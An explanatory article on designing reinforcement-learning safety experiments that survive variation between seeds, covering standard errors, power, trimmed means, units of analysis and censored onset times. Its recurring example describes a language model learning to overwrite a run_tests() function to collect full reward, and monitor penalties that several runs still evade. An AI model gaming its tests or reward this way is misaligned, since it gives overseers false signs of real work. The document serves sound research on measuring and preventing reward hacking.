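# Designing Reinforcement-Learning Safety Experiments That Can Detect Effects Despite Variation Between Seeds

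## What a training-time safety experiment compares, and why repeated runs disagree

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of language models use it after a first phase of training on text, often on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass tests. If a shortcut earns the reward without the work the developers wanted, training strengthens the shortcut just as it would strengthen a real solution. Researchers call this reward hacking. A training-time safety intervention changes the training to prevent it, for example by subtracting reward whenever a detector flags a hack.

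To learn whether an intervention works, researchers train some models with it and some without, and compare them. But two training runs with identical settings can produce very different results because they use different random numbers. An experiment with only a few models may therefore miss a real benefit, or appear to show one that does not exist.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a small example of all this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about four billion weights, on programming problems from the website LeetCode. A response earns 3.0 points if it passes every test and another 0.5 if the code compiles. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, which opens a loophole. If the response defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces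 the real one, and even a version that does nothing earns the full 3.5 points.

The model isn't told about the loophole, and *Steering RL Training* (2025), the blog post in which the same researchers first described the environment, reports that it hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its responses before this training began. Each training step uses 16 responses to each of 16 problems, 256 in all, so at that rate a hacking attempt appears about once every four steps. Its effect depends on the other responses to the same problem, because the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores them against one another. If fifteen honest attempts at a hard problem compile but fail, and the sixteenth response hacks successfully, the hack scores almost four standard deviations above its group's average, and the update pushes the weights strongly towards it. On an easy problem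 that most of the other responses had solved, the same hack would have received very little reinforcement. Chance therefore affects when a hack first appears and how much it is reinforced, and every update changes the odds of the next one. Wong and colleagues saw hacking emerge earlier in some training runs than in others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), which uses the same coding environment, lists variability across training runs among the main challenges for such methods.

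A run is one complete training of a model, from its starting weights to its final checkpoint, the copy of the weights saved at the end. A seed is the number that starts a run's random-number generators and so fixes the random choices they control. An arm is one of the training conditions under comparison. In the coding environment, one arm leaves the loophole open without intervening. Another leaves it open but penalises responses that a monitor flags. Most runs with a simple penalty of this kind still hacked. A third arm closes the loophole, which shows how well the model learns to program when it cannot cheat. Wong and colleagues trained every arm on ten seeds, at 8 to 12 GPU-hours a run, and kept the other training settings the same.

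The run-level outcome is the single number that summarises a run for the comparison, such as the share of the finished model's responses to unseen problems that exploit the loophole. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, treat this number as a random variable. A training recipe has a whole distribution of possible outcomes, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and each run draws one value from it. The average effect over seeds is then

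μ(intervention) − μ(control),

the difference between the two means. Nobody can observe it directly, since that would take endless runs, so researchers estimate it by the difference between the averages of the runs they have. It is a fact about the two recipes and not about any two models. If a lab trains one model in each arm, the gap between them is the effect of the intervention plus the luck of both runs, with no way to tell the parts from each other.

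### What a seed controls and what it leaves loose

Running ten seeds can vary different things in different experiments. When researchers train a network from scratch, the seed usually determines all of its starting weights. Most language-model experiments start from one fixed pretrained model, which removes all or nearly all of that variation. Many of them, including Wong and colleagues', train only a small set of added weights called an adapter, part of which commonly starts from random values. The seed may also determine the order of the problems. It may affect the model's responses too, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and a sampler draws one.

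In the coding environment, the seed shuffles the data and initializes the random number generators in Python, NumPy, PyTorch and CUDA. Wong and colleagues describe data order as the seed's main effect. *WinDOM* (2026), on models that learn to click the right element of a screen, is unusually exact about what the seed does. The seed picks the 8,000 training prompts from a larger pool, shuffles them, and controls the sampling of responses. All three runs start from byte-identical checkpoints.

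The environment can have its own random features, and an average over seeds reflects only the sources of randomness that were varied. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), which tests agents in the game Minecraft, uses one seed to generate the world and another to govern the agent. Its main results use five agent seeds, all with world seed 31. They therefore show how results vary between agents on the same terrain, but not how those agents would perform on other terrain.

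The seed does not control all the randomness in a run. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, a computer evaluates (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ as 0, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 as 0.1. Software for graphics processors uses whichever order is fastest, which can depend on how many requests it is handling together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes giving a large model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token and uses no random numbers. This produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the software used routines that add in the same order whatever the load, all 1,000 responses were identical.

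Such differences rarely matter to someone reading an answer. In reinforcement learning, however, the responses are the training data, so one changed token can turn a failed test into a passed one, which can change the reward, the weights, and every later response. The update step can also vary between runs. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the library's official guidance, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds, and lists several fast routines that compute weight adjustments nondeterministically unless the user turns on deterministic behavior. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), a study of language models that interpret time series, used seed 42 for its training runs but did not enforce the deterministic routines, and notes that a rerun on another system might not produce the same weights.

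Engineers can remove this remaining variation by making the computation deterministic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two independent GRPO runs on an eight-billion-parameter model with identical training curves. Deterministic generation of responses was about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. That seems right, because determinism makes seed 7 give the same result twice but doesn't reduce the difference between seeds 7 and 8. A lab that wants to estimate an average effect from independent runs would generally do better to use the extra computing time to run more seeds.

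### Differences between models and errors in measuring them

Suppose ten finished models from one arm show ten different hacking rates. Part of the spread is between-run variance, the real differences in how much the models hack, which would remain even with a perfect test. The rest is evaluation noise, the error from measuring each model with a limited number of prompts and sampled answers.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on two harmless sets of instructions and answers, five times for each combination, changing only the seed. They then gave every model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled as its harmfulness score. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through the Dolly dataset, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. A safety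 measure that lowered harmfulness by five percentage points could easily look useless, or even damaging, if a researcher compared one unlucky model that had it with one lucky model that did not.

Some of the nine-point range, from 0.73 to 0.82, is probably evaluation noise, because Fraser and colleagues report it while discussing how variation from training seeds and from sampling compounds at temperature 0.7. When they tested single models five times at that temperature, where the sampler draws at random, the scores moved noticeably between tests of the same model. At temperature 0, they attribute all the remaining variation to the training seed. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, random sampling of answers gives a standard deviation of roughly 2 points at most, which would usually keep the highest and lowest of five scores within 5 points of each other. The reported range is wider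 than that, but it is also the worst case from a sizeable set of models, datasets and checkpoints, so it overstates the typical spread. The study also used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the sampled responses are a further source of divergence, but how much they widen the spread will depend on the task.

How much of the noise comes from training and how much from evaluation varies greatly between experiments. *WinDOM* always takes the most probable token during evaluation, and three repeats of one test on different processors each gave 278 correct answers out of 510. The differences between its three seeds, at most 0.9 percentage points, therefore came from training. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), by contrast, three nearly identical reinforcement-learning runs (one had a different learning rate) differed by 2.7 to 5.3 points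 on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks, and the paper attributes most of this to evaluation sampling.

The remedy depends on which kind of variation dominates. More prompts and more sampled answers reduce evaluation noise but not between-run variance. Ten thousand responses from one model still come from one training run, so an error bar calculated from them describes only that model. *Decoupling Perception from Description* states that its intervals, which come from individual requests to fixed models, do not cover variation across training runs.

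### Standard errors, false positives and power

The standard deviation of an arm measures how far a single run typically falls from the arm's average. The standard error does the same for an estimate: it measures how far the estimate would typically miss if someone repeated the whole experiment with new seeds. For the average of n independent runs with standard deviation s it is s/√n. For the difference between two arms of n runs each, the uncertainties of both arms add up under the root:

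standard error = √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n).

The square root is what makes precision expensive, since halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the observed difference, made by a procedure that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated experiments. It extends roughly two standard errors to each side, and further when there are few runs, because the standard deviation is then estimated less precisely. If the interval excludes zero, researchers usually call the difference statistically significant. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the arms did not truly differ, and the customary threshold for significance is 0.05.

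With that threshold, an experiment on an intervention that does nothing still has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing to show an effect, which is called a false positive. Colas and colleagues give an example from Half-Cheetah, a benchmark in which a simulated robot learns to run. They compared two algorithms with the same true performance, running each on five seeds. The p-value was still 0.031, and the confidence interval for the difference, 259 to 1,564 points of reward, excluded zero.

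A false negative is the opposite error, in which the test misses an effect that exists. Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a stated size if it exists. It rises as the standard error shrinks relative to that effect, and falls if researchers set a stricter threshold to guard against false positives. A non-significant result from an experiment with low power is weak evidence that an intervention failed, because an intervention that worked would often have produced the same result. The effect size to plan for is the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference between arms that would change a decision.

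### An invented example

From here on, an invented example will be used to compare techniques. A lab is considering a penalty on detected reward hacks and can do 20 training runs, divided between a control arm and an intervention arm. In the control arm, the finished models hack in 40% of their responses on average. The between-run standard deviation is 20 percentage points in each arm, so a control model that hacks 20% or 60% of the time would not be unusual. Because the penalty has drawbacks, the lab would adopt it only if it lowered the average hacking rate by at least 15 points, to 25% or less, which makes 15 points the smallest effect of interest. With ten runs in each arm, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points.

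## How many runs current studies use and what they report

Ten runs in each arm would be more than most published studies use. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the deep reinforcement-learning papers (those that train neural networks) at ICML 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the eighteen that used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which algorithms learn to control simulated robots, eleven used three to five runs and only three used more than ten. *AdaStop* also proposes a test that adds runs until the result is clear.

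By 2022 researchers had known for some years that five runs can mislead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a standard algorithm called TRPO ten times on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves, which plot reward against training time, looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave an average p-value of 0.0016 across training. Henderson and colleagues show only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so their example shows that seeds alone can produce such a gap but not how often they do. They recommended no fixed number of runs and suggested power analysis instead. They also criticised papers that picked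 the best few runs from a larger set, which biases a result however many runs there are.

### Averages and intervals for a handful of runs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual number of runs at three to ten. It notes that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari video games take over 1,000 GPU-days. Agarwal and colleagues accepted that most researchers would never do many runs, and asked how to report the results of so few runs honestly.

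To find out how much luck had affected published results, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games on which most earlier papers had used three or five runs. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100, treating each set as a separate paper. The median score across games, the usual summary, varied so much between sets that estimating it reliably would have taken 50 to 100 runs. They proposed using the interquartile mean, which varies less, and computing a confidence interval for it with the stratified bootstrap.

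The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of all the scores, leaving out the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it is the average of the middle 130 of 260 scores.

The bootstrap estimates how much a summary would vary with new runs by resampling the existing ones. For each game, it draws ten scores at random with replacement from the ten observed, so some scores can appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the interquartile mean of the 260 drawn scores and repeats this thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. "Stratified" means that scores are drawn separately for each game, so every game contributes ten scores and no resample consists mostly of easy games.

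Agarwal and colleagues checked these intervals against 200 runs of one algorithm. The intervals worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three, even though three runs per game gave 78 scores in total. A safety experiment often has a single task, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that the bootstrap is less useful in that case because a few scores represent the whole distribution poorly.

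If results are distributed symmetrically, a 95% bootstrap interval computed from three runs on one task contains the true mean only 75% of the time. Of the 27 equally likely resamples, one (3.7%) consists of the lowest run drawn three times. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at the bottom, so the interval reaches down to the lowest run and, by the same reasoning, up to the highest. It misses the true mean whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it, which happens one time in four.

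### Why safety studies should not trim their worst runs

Trimming makes sense on a performance benchmark when the goal is to measure how well an algorithm generally plays. Atari scores are usually scaled so that an average human gets 1, and two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues examined scored above 50 on one game, James Bond. Either algorithm's untrimmed mean over 55 games would largely reflect that game.

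A safety researcher usually has the opposite interest. Suppose the ten intervention runs in the invented example produce eight models that hack in 15% of their responses and two that hack in 65%. The mean is 25%, just low enough for the lab to adopt the penalty. The interquartile mean drops the two lowest and two highest runs and averages the other six, which gives 15%. This makes the penalty look ten points better than it is, because the two models on which it failed are excluded.

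Mathieu and colleagues plotted 30 runs for each of four well-known algorithms on a simulated hopping robot and found that the distributions of outcomes usually had several peaks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives heavy tails and double peaks as its reason for using the interquartile mean. It first compared methods on three seeds, then added six more in each of four environments and averaged the middle five of the nine runs. This keeps one odd run from deciding the comparison. But if the low peak consists of runs in which the repair failed, the average excludes up to two such runs in nine.

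*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports both the percentage of all episodes that were safe and the interquartile mean over seeds. Each method was trained on ten seeds, and every trained controller was tested in 1,000 episodes. In one task, a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, had to follow a vertical loop without rising above three metres. With constrained policy optimization, an established method used for comparison, 70.0% of all episodes were safe, but the interquartile mean was 83.3%. These two figures would result if seven of the ten controllers were always safe and three never were. The interquartile mean can also make a method look worse. On a lane-keeping task, another established method was safe in 30.0% of episodes, but its interquartile mean was 16.7%. In both cases the interquartile mean was closer to the result for most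 seeds, as it is meant to be. The paper also lists the worst violation for every method, which for the quadrotor trained with constrained policy optimization was 2.41 metres above the ceiling.

In one comparison, *SafeExplorer* (2026), a paper on robots that learn with fewer falls, goes further than trimming and averages only over the seeds that reached a reward target. This average leaves out the failed seeds, but the accompanying plot shows how many of the ten seeds succeeded and marks the methods that never reached the target.

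Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position*, without reference to AI safety, that anyone who wants reliable algorithms should choose a summary that includes the lower tail, and they use the ordinary mean. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a plot that suits safety work better than their trimmed average. It shows the fraction of runs above each possible score, so it includes every run. Applied to hacking rates, the plot would show that two models in ten hacked more than half the time.

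### Where the figure of 100 seeds comes from

Jordan and colleagues also conclude that researchers should not rely on bootstrap intervals for general benchmarks with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm-environment pair. For highly cited papers that used one, three or five seeds, they estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing.

The study behind this used eight algorithms and fourteen small classic environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart. These environments run so fast that Jordan and colleagues could run each of the 112 pairings of algorithm and environment about 334,000 times and treat the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 simulated experiments from these runs at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per pairing. Each simulated experiment gave every algorithm an overall score across the environments, with a bootstrap interval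 around it. They counted an experiment as a failure if any of the eight intervals missed the true score, and looked for the number of seeds at which no more than 5% of experiments failed.

The number of seeds needed depended on how the environments were weighted. For equal weights, the paper gives inconsistent thresholds, above 100 seeds in the main text but 50 in a figure caption. Another scheme picks the weights so that no algorithm can come first merely because the weights favour it. Its intervals were reliable from roughly ten seeds, but only because they were so wide that they seldom distinguished the algorithms. Finding the best algorithm under that scheme could take 1,000 seeds or more.

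The figure of 100 therefore applies to rankings of many algorithms over many environments. All eight intervals have to be right at once, so Jordan and colleagues divided the permitted error by 112. Each end of an interval then depends on about the two most extreme of 10,000 resamples, where a bootstrap from few runs is least reliable. The scores are also ratios to other algorithms' performance, which itself has to be estimated. An experiment with one intervention, one control arm and one environment needs only one interval for one difference, and has none of these complications.

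The bootstrap has the same weakness here, but in a milder form. For the difference between two arms of ten runs, a bootstrap interval is on average about 10% narrower than the standard interval based on the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. With three runs per arm, it is roughly 40% narrower. The lab in the invented example would do better to use the t-distribution. A ranking of eight algorithms needs 100 seeds, but that is no reason to think the lab's comparison does too.

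### Seed counts in 2025 and 2026

Most recent studies of language models still use few runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) studied a form of reward hacking in which a model earns its reward with programs that are correct on small inputs but too slow on large ones. They trained models under six rewards, from loose to strict, in three settings. They used three seeds for three of the rewards, in one setting, at two model sizes. The other results come from single runs.

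In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions with a search engine. They retrained their method and two competitors with five seeds each. Their method answered 42.8% of questions correctly on average, against 40.4% for the competitor trained in the most similar way, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.8 points for both. They call five seeds "a modest sample" and describe the gap as consistent without testing its significance. The gap is nearly five standard errors, so they were more cautious than necessary. The other competitor scored 42.9%, too close to their method to distinguish with five seeds. They ran these checks only on the three-billion-weight models, not the larger ones.

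Studies often compromise by repeating only their most important result. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) trains one model on medical questions with three seeds and uses one seed for every other combination of model and subject. The three runs had a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points at their peak on the main benchmark, and the paper offers this as a check that the single runs are not anomalous. The check is weak because, if outcomes follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.4 estimated from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5. A small spread in one combination also does not guarantee a small spread in the others.

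The spread between seeds can also depend on what is measured, even in the same models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds so that it would reason in Greek. Benchmark scores varied more between seeds than they did with any change the study made to the data or recipe. Yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, and the length of their reasoning varied little between them. Three seeds were therefore enough to establish the language of reasoning but too few to judge a small change in accuracy.

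Other studies report only one training run for each model and method. Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, fine-tuned seven language models on the models' own rewritten answers to sensitive prompts, to make them more helpful without making them less safe. Their significance tests compare results across prompts and across parts of the data, so they account for evaluation noise but not for variance between training runs. Evaluation noise can be large. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine fixed models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with results least stable on small tests such as a 30-problem mathematics contest. Differences between training runs can be even larger. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports three training seeds that scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on the same mathematics test, and estimates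 that scores vary roughly fifty times as much between training seeds as between repeated evaluations of one model. A study that trained only the first of those models and tested it five times would have reported about 75% with a very small error.

At the other extreme, *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), which is not a safety study, uses 50 training seeds for every method. Its agents store what they learn in either tables or small networks, so each run takes little compute.

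The following table gives the run counts for seven recent papers that propose or compare safety interventions, including *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning in fast simulations. These papers are not a random sample, so the proportions can't be reliably generalized to the field.

| Study | What it trains | Training seeds per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Manoranjan and colleagues | Seven language models, by supervised fine-tuning | 1 for each model |
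| Zheng and colleagues | Language models with 7 and 32 billion weights, on programming | 3 for half the rewards in one setting, otherwise 1 |
| *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* | Agents in four simulated environments | 3, later 9 |
| Wong and colleagues | An adapter for a language model with 4 billion weights, on programming | 10 |
| *SafeExplorer* | Simulated robots | 10 |
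| Yun and colleagues | A simulated vehicle and a simulated quadrotor | 10 |
| *CRAX* | Simulated robots and other agents | 20 |

Within this sample, studies whose runs need less compute tend to use more seeds. Even ten seeds can be too few to tell whether two methods differ. In *SafeExplorer*, the new method reached one reward target for HalfCheetah on 3 of 10 seeds and a competing method reached it on 5 of 10, a difference far from significant (p = 0.65). The competing method would have needed to reach the target on at least 9 of 10 seeds for the difference to be significant.

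### When a few runs are enough

The first defence of experiments with few runs is that more runs would be too expensive. One run of the 32-billion-weight model in Zheng and colleagues' main setting used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours, or about 11,000 GPU-hours. Twenty such runs would take about 225,000 GPU-hours, compared with 160 to 240 for twenty runs in Wong and colleagues' coding environment. Few groups could pay for the larger experiment, and it would be a loss if nobody published work on large models for that reason. But the expense doesn't make results from a few runs more reliable, so such studies should make weaker claims. Jordan and colleagues also suggest changing the question. A researcher can freeze a training run partway, change one component, train briefly, measure the effect and then restore the original state. This takes little compute and shows how a component acts in one run,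 but not what it does on average over seeds.

A better defence is that some effects are too large for variation between seeds to explain. Zheng and colleagues found that the large model trained under a loose reward exceeded time or memory limits on 17.3% of hard problems, compared with 8.7% under the strictest reward, with standard deviations across three seeds of 1.3 and 0.9 points. The gap is more than nine standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The invented lab could not use this defence, because with three runs per arm its standard error would be about 16 points, larger than the 15-point effect it needs to detect. The defence therefore holds when the effect is several times the between-run standard deviation and someone has measured that standard deviation on the same outcome in a similar setting. A single run per arm cannot establish either condition.

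Researchers also point to replication across models and tasks. Zheng and colleagues saw the same trade-off between slow programs and wrong ones in all three settings and at both model sizes, which is unlikely to happen by chance. For estimating an average effect, such replication can be as good as extra seeds. If the invented lab trained each of ten base models once with the penalty and once without, its standard error would still be about 9 points, provided the penalty worked equally well on all of them and each model's runs varied as much as before. The lab would also learn whether the benefit extends beyond one model.

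Manoranjan and colleagues found that fine-tuning made five of their seven models more helpful, but not the two from the company Mistral, and suggest that this family may be harder to steer. Because they did only one run per model, an unlucky seed is another possible explanation. It is the less likely one for the larger Mistral model, since a separate fine-tuning run on answers from a stronger model also failed, but that second run succeeded for the smaller model. Significance tests across prompts cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

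Large effects and replication across tasks don't help much when the concern is an occasional bad run. If an intervention fails on one seed in five, three runs will all look fine about half the time, and ten runs will all look fine about one time in ten. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* reports success on all 50 seeds and gives a 95% interval for the probability that a new seed succeeds, with a lower bound of 92.9%. By the same formula, the lower bound would be 72% after ten successes in ten runs and 44% after three in three.

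## Choosing what to measure in each run

The same twenty runs can produce a clear result or an inconclusive one, depending on what researchers measure in each. The measure determines how much an intervention can change the outcome and how much the outcome varies by chance.

### Dividing a budget between runs and test responses

Suppose a lab trains n runs in an arm and tests each finished model on m responses. Run i has a true hacking rate of μ + bᵢ, where μ is the arm's mean and bᵢ is the luck of that run. The variance of bᵢ is the between-run variance, σ_b². Each test response adds an error with variance σ_w², and averaging m independent errors reduces this to σ_w²/m. Variances of independent quantities add, so the measured rate of one run has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/m, and the average of n runs has

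variance of the arm's mean = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/n.

Only n reduces the first term, so even unlimited testing leaves σ_b²/n.

If a run costs c_r and a test response costs c_s, a budget C buys n = C/(c_r + m·c_s) runs. Substituting this into the formula gives

(σ_b² + σ_w²/m)(c_r + m·c_s)/C.

Multiplied out, the top of this fraction has two terms that depend on m: σ_b²·c_s·m, which grows with m, and σ_w²·c_r/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, so the best number of responses per model is

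m = (σ_w/σ_b) × √(c_r/c_s).

In the invented example, control models hack in 40% of their responses on average and σ_b is 0.20. Each response either hacks or doesn't, so a random response from a random control model has variance 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Subtracting the between-run variance of 0.04 leaves σ_w² = 0.20. A run in Wong and colleagues' coding environment generates 102,400 responses over 400 steps, and testing needs no weight updates, so a test response should take at most about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a run. The best m is then about 700 responses per model, which adds less than 1% to the compute and less than 1% to the variance. With only ten responses per model, the standard error of the difference between arms would rise from 9 points to about 11, the same effect as losing nearly a third of the runs.

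How the lab spreads the 700 responses over prompts also matters. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small agents to find a red ball in a grid world, using 30 seeds for each of two network designs, and tested every finished agent three more times on 64 fixed maps. The study's variance formula has an extra term because one agent may find a map easy that another finds hard. Testing on more maps shrinks this term, but repeating tests on the same maps does not. By the same reasoning, one response to each of 700 prompts is better than ten responses to each of 70.

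### How much of the spread comes from training

Using the formula requires rough estimates of σ_b and σ_w. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three seeds of one recipe scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek test of about 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The study gives the sampling error as ±3.4 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the sampling standard deviation is about 1.7 points, and the variance between runs is about six times the sampling variance. The study describes training variance as roughly twice the sampling error, but it compares the full range of 7.7 points with a margin of error. Three runs are too few to estimate the ratio of variances well, since the study's 95% interval for the standard deviation between runs is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

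The low-scoring model also left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. The missing lines may explain part of its lower score, so a measure that depended less on the answer line might have varied less between seeds.

Equally good models trained with different seeds can score differently on a fixed test because they fail on different questions. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points across runs, but Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points on unlimited new photographs of the same kind. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points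 better than average on the other half.

Jordan found two exceptions, and both look more like safety experiments. The first was unstable fine-tuning, as with the language model BERT-large, where most of the spread between runs was real, accounting for a standard deviation of 2.08 points out of the 2.24 observed. Reinforcement learning that sometimes ends in hacking is unstable in much the same way. The second was testing on images from a different source than the training images, which also made the real differences larger. Safety tests often use prompts unlike those in training.

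Some recent studies of reinforcement learning still find mostly evaluation noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) used a model's sampled answers to classify problems by difficulty. Repeating the classification with new samples from a single checkpoint reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between training seeds.

Training data can also add variation. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) crossed three independent draws of training data with eight seeds each. Evaluation was deterministic, so it added no variance, and the seed explained at most 10% of the variance. The rest came from the data draw and from variation that neither factor explained. Reusing one dataset for every run would hide the variance due to the draw.

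These results vary too much to give a general ratio, but a lab can estimate its own with little compute by saving every final checkpoint and testing it again with new samples. The variance between repeated tests of one model estimates σ_w²/m, and subtracting this from the variance between the models' scores gives an estimate of σ_b².

### Why prompts do not count as extra runs

The unit of analysis is what a statistical test counts as one independent observation. Researchers assign the intervention to whole runs, so the run is the unit. All responses from one model share the same bᵢ.

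Suppose the hypothetical lab tests each of its twenty models on 200 prompts and treats the 2,000 responses in each arm as independent. It would calculate a standard error of 1.5 points for the difference between arms, but the true standard error is still about 9 points. A penalty with no effect would then produce a statistically significant difference about three times in four, instead of one time in twenty.

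*Steering RL Training*, the first benchmark of interventions in the coding environment, trained three seeds per intervention and sampled ten responses to each test problem. It averaged the resulting 30 scores for each problem and tested significance with a paired t-test on those averages, paired by problem. Such a test can show that these three models hack more than three others on problems of this type, but not that three new runs would do the same.

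The difference matters because most runs in the benchmark either stayed clean or hacked on 40 to 60% of problems. With a penalty based on a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, one of the three runs hacked, and the average hacking rate was 15%. A rise from about 0% to 15%, averaged over more than a hundred problems, would almost certainly be significant in a test that treats problems as the unit. With seeds as the unit, two runs at zero and one above zero always give t = 1 and p = 0.42 against a clean baseline, however much the third run hacked. The benchmark also reports how many of the three runs hacked, which shows the uncertainty better. According to the benchmark, looking at a single run would often have led to wrong conclusions.

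### The final hacking rate and a yes-or-no verdict

When runs fall into two groups like this, a natural choice is to record only whether each run hacked. Wong and colleagues made this their main measure in the coding environment when they moved to ten seeds. They count a run as hacking if its exploiting responses outnumber its correct ones. They also count runs whose correctness falls below half the untrained model's rate.

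A verdict of this kind works well if the threshold falls in a gap between two groups of runs, but if many runs end near the threshold, small errors can flip their verdicts. Reveron-Fonseca's agents counted as having "acquired" the task if they succeeded on at least 75% of 32 maps at two consecutive checks, and many of the better agents were not far above that level. Retesting the same saved networks changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the verdict's variance, but only 25% of the variance in the difference in final success between the two designs.

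Reveron-Fonseca calculates that detecting a 10-point difference would take 93 seeds with the verdict and 11 with final success. This comparison makes the verdict look somewhat worse than it is, because a 10-point difference is not equivalent on the two scales. The designs actually differed by 25 points in final success and by 87 points in the share of runs that acquired the task (26 of 30 against none). By the same formula, two seeds would have been enough with either outcome, though the formula is too optimistic for so few runs.

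The invented lab would lose information by recording only a verdict for each run. If hacking rates roughly follow a bell curve in each arm, about 31% of control models and 11% of intervention models would hack more than half the time. Detecting that difference takes about twice as many runs as detecting the 15-point drop in the average hacking rate. Even with the best threshold, halfway between the two averages, the lab would need about one and a half times as many runs as it would to compare average rates.

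The lab cannot be sure of the shape of its distribution from a few runs. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, results fell into two groups, but a statistical test on five seeds did not detect this (p = 0.38), and the second group became visible only with the tenth seed. The average hacking rate is a safe choice whether or not the runs form groups. If every run ends near zero or near 50%, the average mainly reflects how many ended near 50%, and if rates vary smoothly, it uses all the information in them.

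### Onset step and runs that never hack

Final hacking rates are of little use when every run in both arms ends up hacking. The onset step, the first training step at which the hacking rate passes a set threshold, can still show that an intervention delayed hacking. Onset also varies by chance. *SimHack* (2026), which analysed 325 runs, found that a model's initial tendency to hack did not fully determine the onset step.

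Researchers need to define onset carefully, since a fluctuating curve may cross a threshold, fall back and cross again. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) smooths two signals (the gap between the flawed reward and a clean one, and the frequency of the shortcut) and defines onset as the first step at which both pass their thresholds. The study applies 12 pairs of thresholds chosen in advance and uses the most common onset step, so that the result doesn't depend on a single pair.

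If a run has not hacked when training stops at step 400, its onset step is censored, meaning we know only that any onset would come after step 400. Suppose all ten control runs start hacking around step 100, while five of the ten runs with the penalty start then and the other five never hack. Dropping the five clean runs would leave an average onset of about 100 in both arms and make the penalty look useless. Recording their onset as 400 would raise the penalty arm's average to 250, but that number depends on when training stopped. It would have been 450 if training had continued to step 800.

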